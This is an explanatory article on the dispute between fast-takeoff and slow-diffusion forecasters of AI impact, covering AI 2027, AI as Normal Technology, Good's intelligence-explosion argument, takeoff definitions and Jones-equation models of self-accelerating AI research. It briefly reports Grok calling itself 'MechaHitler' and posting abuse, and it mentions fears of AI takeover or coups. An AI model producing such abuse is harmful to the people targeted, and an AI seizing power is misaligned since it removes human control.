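# How fast AI capability turns into transformative impact: the dispute between fast-takeoff and slow-diffusion forecasters

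## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and forecasters disagree about how soon this will change the world outside the companies that build them. Some expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and to bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution soon afterwards. Others expect capable systems to alter the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because firms and regulators adapt slowly and physical processes take time. The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, both from April 2025, are the best-known statements of the two views, and many forecasters hold views between them.

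The two camps are closer on the next few years than their reputations suggest. Later in 2025, several of their writers published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of the time. They also would not have been much surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. These expectations are compatible because there are several steps between a high test score and a change in the world. The camps disagree mostly about how long those steps take and whether AI can shorten them.

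### From a test score to a changed economy

An AI system's *capability* is what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Tests measure capability directly. For example, SWE-bench, a well-known software engineering test, gives a model a reported fault in a real open-source program and uses automated tests to check whether the model's repair works. A high score shows that AI can do the task under test conditions, where someone has already chosen the problem, described it and built a way to mark the answer.

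Doing the task reliably in real work is harder. An engineer gets vague requests, works in undocumented code, and has to notice when a request makes no sense. Asterisk's joint essay attributes much of the difficulty to the long tail of rare errors. A system can do well on average and still, in its worst cases, behave far worse than any person would. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient flight but will not send a client to London instead of Paris. Newer models still have such gaps. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An AI that errs now and then is already useful where a person can easily check its work, so AI-written code may run a shop's website long before it runs an aircraft.

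Then an organisation has to hand the task over to the AI. A bank that wants AI to write its payment software must decide who reviews the code, which systems the AI may touch and who is responsible for failures, and it must rebuild its tools and routines to match. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates capability from adoption in research work: AI could match human researchers at equal cost while companies kept employing the humans, because of slow adoption or regulation. AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

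A handover may still change output, employment or power very little. If, for example, writing code takes up half of an engineer's week, an AI that did all the coding instantly would at most double what the engineer gets done, because design decisions and meetings would take as long as before. A *bottleneck* is an input or task that limits the whole process because AI cannot supply it in quantity. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. In this example, even an enormous uplift in coding gives an uplift of at most 2x for the whole job. Sales may not rise to match if customers do not want twice as much software, and the engineer may stay employed by doing more of the other work.

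Outside software, the remaining delays are often physical or legal. In a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden catastrophe, said that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest is "bureaucratic time" (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for explosive AI progress, likewise accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory compliance take time. Power can shift on a different schedule from the economy. A state with better AI might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, with little change in its national accounts.

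### Timeline, takeoff and diffusion

A *timeline* is the date when a forecaster expects AI to reach a stated level of capability. Some of the apparent disagreement over timelines arises because forecasters choose different levels. Asterisk's joint essay uses *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) for AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, faster and more cheaply. A forecaster who means a competent office assistant will name an earlier year without expecting faster progress.

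*Takeoff* is the period from a stated starting point, such as the automation of AI research, to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts months to about a year, and a slow one lasts many years. Authors choose different start and end points. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates the gap between the two in *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Both of his points are defined by what AI could do, so takeoff can end before most firms have adopted any of it.

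*Diffusion* is the adoption of a technology by firms, public bodies and households, including the changes in work that its use requires. *Transformative impact* is change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists often measure it as a lasting jump in economic growth.

When AI capability arrives and how fast it spreads can vary independently. Capability may come early and spread slowly: AI could match the best software engineers by 2030 while hospitals and ministries take until the 2050s to reorganise around it. It may also come late and spread almost at once. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds something close to this view. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, and thinks the world economy may afterwards double every few months, compared with every fifteen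 years now. An early date can also go with a gradual takeoff, a combination that *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* recommends. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff with hardly any diffusion, because he thinks world output will stay on trend until AI abruptly ends it.

Still, each can influence the others. Strong AGI would by definition learn a new job as well as a person does, so employers could adopt it without redesigning the workplace around its weaknesses, and it might spread faster than any earlier software. In Asterisk's joint essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that capability instead depends on deployment, because building strong AGI would require feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress.

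### Two yardsticks of capability

Cunningham and colleagues name two common measures of AI capability and warn that both have flaws. One is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

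The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Models eventually reach the top of any one benchmark, so combining many allows comparison over a longer period. Both measures describe performance in tests, not whether anyone has used the model for work.

### Good's argument and the debate over it

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website about failed forecasts,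 Good thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. It did not, but that does not settle whether an intelligence explosion would follow if one were built.

Chan and colleagues now use *intelligence explosion* for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. They call a milder case *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They also point to the gap in Good's reasoning, which is that each better machine may face a harder design problem than the last, or may have to wait for something that intelligence does not supply. In either case, the improvements can continue but slow down.

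Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the condition for an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one successor, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and because a small share of the neutrons emerge with a delay, their number doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Speed therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long a round lasts. AI also has quick and slow rounds, since a company can use better software for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.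 Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from the analogy, rightly, since the behavior of uranium is not evidence about the return on AI research.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated fast takeoff on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself and outgrow the rest of the world. He guessed that about ten major insights were missing, partly because evolution, a slow and simple process, had produced the human brain. Hanson thought content mattered more than clever architecture. He argued that a mind, like New York City, is powerful because of how much it contains, and that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He pointed to the arrival of humans,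 farming and industry, after each of which the economy grew a hundred or more times faster. The pioneers of industry still gained only a modest lead, because they needed trading partners and others could copy them. Hanson gave the basement scenario a small chance, but enough to justify some people working on it.

The idea that transformative AI might come from a small project in a basement has dated badly. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Whether one company could pull away from the rest is still an open question. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an enormous acceleration would start in one place or across the whole economy. Neither was defending today's slow-diffusion view that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson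 a forecast that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.

### What "slow" means

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" made the argument testable by defining a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He reasoned that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have slightly worse AI, which would already be valuable enough to accelerate the economy. In a fast takeoff, by contrast, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

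In Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky disputed the inference that slightly worse technology has only slightly smaller effects. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the planet. Christiano had already responded to this example in his essay, arguing that evolution never optimised chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies optimise AI for it at every stage. This weakens the analogy but doesn't address Yudkowsky's other point, that regulation may keep useful AI out of use until a much stronger system arrives.

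The historical record tends to support Christiano's view. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search of estimates of past world output for exceptions to his pattern, in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The search found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one earlier, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for those millennia are sparse, and the exceptions fall in a period of the kind of upheaval that the dispute is about.

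By economic standards, Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, some six times the 3% he started from. A forecaster who expects AI to add a percentage point or two to growth therefore rejects both his slow and fast cases. AI Impacts also gives the scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale. The word "slow" also misleads because people hear it as a claim that AI will arrive late, a complaint made in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. But Christiano's slow takeoff requires early effects. If the first one-year doubling were to begin in 2031, world output would have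 to start growing at around 19% a year by 2027.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with a calculation that steady progress can also produce a sudden jump in output. It assumes that AI does the same work as people, so total output is the sum of the two, and that AI's output triples every year. In the year after AI draws level with people, total output rises from two units to four, the first one-year doubling. Four years before drawing level, AI produced about 1% as much as people. Total output also roughly doubles over those four years, which puts this case close to Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the economy grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the technology improved steadily. The acceleration is gentler if people and AI depend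 on each other's work, as in the engineer's half-automated week.

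## The positions and the reasoning behind them

### Short timelines and a fast takeoff

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to the slow-diffusion camp, argues that AI companies can use each new model immediately because they face little regulation and know how to use AI better than anyone. The group expects AI to take over programming first and then the rest of AI research. It defines three stages of this progress. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. A company has a *Superhuman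 AI Researcher* once it would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, which makes it close to strong AGI.

Automated research would then set off the kind of loop that Good described, even without more computers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discussed this loop with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts it will happen soon. Erdil described it as something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks today's weaknesses would then disappear fairly quickly, including AI's need for an enormous number of examples to learn something. The group expects continuous progress that becomes very steep, not a sudden jump.

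In the group's account, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military, and everyone else feels the effects last. Once the companies have superintelligence, they can use it to get past other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group accepts that industry is harder, because it needs robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork. Kokotajlo expects mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü on an interview with him.

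The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. When the writing began, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, his co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. In November 2025, the medians for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a much less demanding milestone, was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

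The current forecast is far more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a new METR report, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7x figure, gives a median of February 2027.

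The evidence for these dates is weak. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave a probability of under 4% to a speedup of 1.7x or more by November 2026. A miss that large means something is wrong with the model, and the group has not settled what it is. The forecasts also leave out politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, though the group wants companies and governments to slow it down.

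Others who take a fast takeoff seriously disagree about how near it is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Christiano argued in 2018 that the economy would speed up for years before any explosion, but he now sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. *Mother Jones* calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

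### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reason from how societies adopt technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean minor.

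They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages and argue that each has its own speed limit. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and *adaptation* is the change in organisations, habits and laws needed to get the full benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters.

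The limits on adoption are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, because institutions can understand and check them. To show what can go wrong with tools that are harder to check, Narayanan and Kapoor describe one from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already begun treating the sepsis.

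Narayanan and Kapoor call the distance between doing a task and doing it dependably the capability–reliability gap, and closing it takes experience in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The process took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much driving each new version could do.

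Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same loop to be slow in most other work, even where nobody's life is at risk. Much of what an organisation knows is only in its employees' heads, so AI may have to learn it sector by sector, or even firm by firm. Privacy concerns stop firms from pooling their data. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict. Automation also makes the automated work cheaper, and people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do. They therefore doubt that AI will suddenly be able to do everything of economic value.

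They say the argument holds even if progress in AI methods can be "arbitrarily sped up". They also claim that building strong AGI needs feedback from real-world use, because they see it as a joint property of a system and its environment, which no laboratory can produce just by training larger models.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to name a year for transformative AI impact. When the AI Futures Project asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They came closest to giving a date in late 2025, when they said they expected there to be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years.

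### Views in between

Erdil expects AI to transform the economy, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he doubts that automating AI research will get there much sooner. He told Patel there is perhaps a 10–20% chance over the next three years of an explosion driven by software alone, with computing power and real-world data roughly fixed. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that even the lower one warrants a serious plan.

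In 2025 Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. The three have argued that AI could eventually make the economy grow far faster than it ever has, mainly by doing ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett explained why in an essay for Epoch AI that year, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research is a small part of the economy, so automating it alone would add less than automating everything else. They also argued that a researcher's job includes planning, coordination and judgement about messy situations, so an AI that could do all of it could do most other office jobs too. If they are right, outsiders should see AI spread through ordinary work before any explosion in AI research.

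Patel objects to slow diffusion for a different reason. In two 2025 essays he argued that companies use AI less than its test scores would lead one to expect because it lacks abilities that every employee has, above all learning on the job. A new employee becomes useful over months by absorbing context and correcting mistakes, whereas a language model largely starts over each time. In his view, an AI that matched a good employee could read a firm's files in minutes, and firms would take it on more readily than a human recruit. This explains well why an office might give up on a chatbot, but it works less well for Narayanan and Kapoor's example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Better equipment exists there, but institutions have failed to install it. Patel's timeline has since shortened, and according to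 thezvi he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects capability almost as early as the AI Futures Project does. He wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI", his term for something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit such a system at first, but that AI would gradually get around many of these limits. He therefore expected fast but not instant change, and estimated that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He has an interest in the technology's success.

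| Position | Timeline | Translation into impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Very fast, because superintelligence removes obstacles |
| Amodei | Powerful AI possibly within one or two years of January 2026 | Fast, with some physical and institutional delay |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Fast once AI can learn on the job |
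| Erdil, with Besiroglu and Barnett | Full automation around 2040 (Erdil's median) | Very fast growth as AI takes over ordinary work |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date; strong AGI not soon | Decades |

Narayanan and Kapoor consider *AI 2027* and their own essay to be coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and warn that combining the two, as the positions in the middle of this table do, may lead to contradictions. But Erdil's position is consistent. He can accept that sufficiently general AI would transform the economy within a few years and still think the evidence for a software explosion is weak.

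### The exchange between the two camps

In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, so evidence about cautious institutions is beside the point. It cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted graphic abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. The group also notes that doctors use ChatGPT while their hospitals deliberate for years over sepsis software. In one study, 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. A language model takes requests in ordinary words, so people can start using it without a budget, a training course or their employer's permission.

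Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access to a product is weak evidence of diffusion, which depends on how much people use the product and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower but more capable "thinking" models in ChatGPT, under 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors come from different questions, so they don't contradict each other. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has missed something still makes the decision herself. The AI Futures Project counts such use as deep adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it ordinary use of a tool.

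The two sides also disagree about how much self-improvement matters to the dispute. The AI Futures Project considers it the main issue. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay because they think many of the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate of a 1.7x research speedup at Anthropic is therefore relevant by their own standard, but it is far from recursive self-improvement because people still direct the research.

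The joint essay in *Asterisk* of November 2025 grew out of a workshop that July, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expected that people whose tasks are taken over by AI can usually move to other tasks, and that when AI takes over part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck. They also expected industries to hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build the tools around them. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* camp adds that things might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if AI matches top humans in most but not all jobs for a long time.

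They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within the next decade, because workers could no longer stay ahead of it by moving to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they think their framework could still help if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

This concession makes Narayanan and Kapoor's case depend heavily on the claim that laboratories cannot build strong AGI on their own. Slow adoption by hospitals and caution among regulators are strong evidence that AI with serious gaps will spread slowly. But if a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory in 2028 and deploy it, Narayanan and Kapoor would no longer expect adjustment to take the usual few decades. The *AI 2027* forecasters think laboratories probably can build it alone. The two camps also disagree about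 how far test scores overstate usefulness. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to overcome its strange failures on simple errands plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer.

### Does superintelligence remove bottlenecks?

The AI Futures Project's claim is most convincing where a shortage of skilled labour slows adoption. A hospital that wants to use AI may have no engineers to connect it to patient records and no managers with time to redesign routines. A superintelligence could do the engineering and draft the new routines, and thousands of hospitals could use copies of it at once. Much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has a similar cause, since firms took years to learn how to organise work around earlier technologies.

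It is harder to see how intelligence alone could overcome an official refusal. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to influence bureaucracies. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the American tariffs of April 2025, which resembled what four popular chatbots recommended when people asked them for a formula. The government denies using AI. Even if it did, this would show that officials consult chatbots, not that an agency would approve a new drug in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligent lobbyist would have to offer officials something they want, and it may well be able to, for example with cheaper medicine or an advantage over a rival state.

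Some waiting is physical. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes five years. A superintelligence might discover a blood test that predicts survival after three months, but doctors would first need evidence that the prediction holds, and the quickest evidence would come from old trials that kept the right samples. So AI could shorten some waits dramatically and others hardly at all. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Lifland shortened the takeoff his model produced because AI would also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, while his colleague Brendan Halstead allowed for unknown delays by setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations.

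Slow adoption of AI by industry matters less if the question is who holds power. The fast-takeoff scenario centers on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Their evidence from hospitals, courts and factories therefore cannot rule out a rapid shift in military power.

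### Does feedback from the real world have to be slow?

The AI Futures Project responds to the example of self-driving cars by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that self-driving cars have taken so long to develop because current AI learns inefficiently from data. The group sees no reason why AI should stay that inefficient, or why human efficiency should be the limit. A better learner could learn much more from the several hundred million conversations that ChatGPT alone has each day.

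The teenager does show that driving itself doesn't require two decades of practice. But she brings about sixteen years of experience with moving objects and other people, and nobody yet knows how to give a machine the equivalent. Lifland accepts part of this objection. He thinks accounting properly for data would probably lengthen his timelines a bit, at least where artificially generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

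Learning a skill is also different from proving that one has it. Society licenses a teenager to drive after a short test because it knows roughly how people who pass such tests drive. It doesn't know this about a new kind of machine. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a machine is at least as safe, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, however quickly it learned. Ten thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need about seven months, and a hundred cars would need sixty years. Feedback can be fast if society allows a large trial of an unproven system, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to refuse.

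This argument is weakest for AI research. Experiments there run on computers, failures usually cost only money, and the company that runs an experiment also decides whether to trust the result. The AI Futures Project expects that if AI can become an excellent researcher from that feedback alone, it will next solve inefficient learning and then apply the solution to driving and medicine. Patel's 2025 objection applies here, since an AI that cannot learn on the job may not be able to replace a whole research staff. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that this problem is already visible. He reports that real research work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than the tests, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete in that work with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected.

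## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Whether the loop that Good described would speed up or fizzle out depends on how much each round of AI research adds to the next. Most models of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly without extra computers, address this question by adapting an equation from economics. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how the number of researchers affects the pace of invention.

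### The Jones equation

*Algorithmic efficiency*, or A, rises when a program needs less computation to reach the same level of capability. If a new training method lets a company build an equally good model with half the computation, A has doubled. The Jones equation links the growth rate of A to the amount of research labour, L:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Below 1, the speedup is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

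A field of human researchers therefore has to keep growing for progress to stay steady. If research effort L grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency A settles at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, or r. At r = 1.5, each doubling of research effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in step with A. Putting A in place of L, and folding the constants together, gives:

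growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β (r is above 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, because each improvement adds more research labour than the harder problems ahead require. If r is below 1, the extra labour isn't enough and progress slows, although it never stops. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year.

Modest differences in r greatly change how long progress takes. If λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. At r = 1.5 that factor is 0.79, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 4.4 times as long as the first doubling alone. At r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, and ten doublings take about 53 times as long as the first. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the thousandfold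 improvement takes about 20 months at r = 1.5 and about 20 years at r = 0.7.

At r = 1.5, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than 5T, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency on a particular date. Hardly anyone believes this prediction, since computation has physical limits and r must eventually fall below 1. The serious claim is that the acceleration could take AI far beyond human ability before then.

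### Estimates of r

The standard objection to an explosion is that ideas get harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. This alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because an AI workforce could grow far faster than any human one. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, but Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated workforce could do the same within months or years at today's pace of efficiency gains. An explosion depends on whether r is above 1 in AI research, which is an empirical question.

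In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI to get central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these results and obtain λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

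The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the loop would lead to an explosion or die out. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which the loop would die out, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

The average λ also looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues themselves say additional researchers tend to duplicate each other's efforts. Other models usually cap λ at 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. This difference is fairly small, and the conclusion depends much more on r than on λ.

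Historical data may also overstate the contribution of better algorithms, because AI companies were using more computing power while their algorithms improved, and the two effects are hard to separate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computation. Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may therefore have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past.

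Other errors could go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equal to several ordinary ones, though a brilliant researcher may be impossible to replace with any number of mediocre ones. The count of researchers is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses anyone who contributed through work in a neighbouring field.

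Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's present computers could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI took as much computing power to run as current models do. They divide the amount of text the computers can generate in a day by the amount a model writes while doing one researcher's daily work. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The 17-month figure starts from today's pace of research and leaves out this jump in staff, so in this respect it is conservative. However, the two million would have to share today's chips, so they could not all test their ideas.

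### Can researchers replace chips?

A company usually has to train a model with a new training method to find out whether the method works. If research labour becomes abundant but computing power doesn't, access to chips may limit how fast research advances.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can get by with few chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon helps little without more of the other. Suppose σ is 0.5, chips and labour count equally, and the company starts with one unit of each. If it kept the same number of chips, adding researchers without limit would at most double its research effort.

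Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. The baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, well above 1, the threshold for substitutes.

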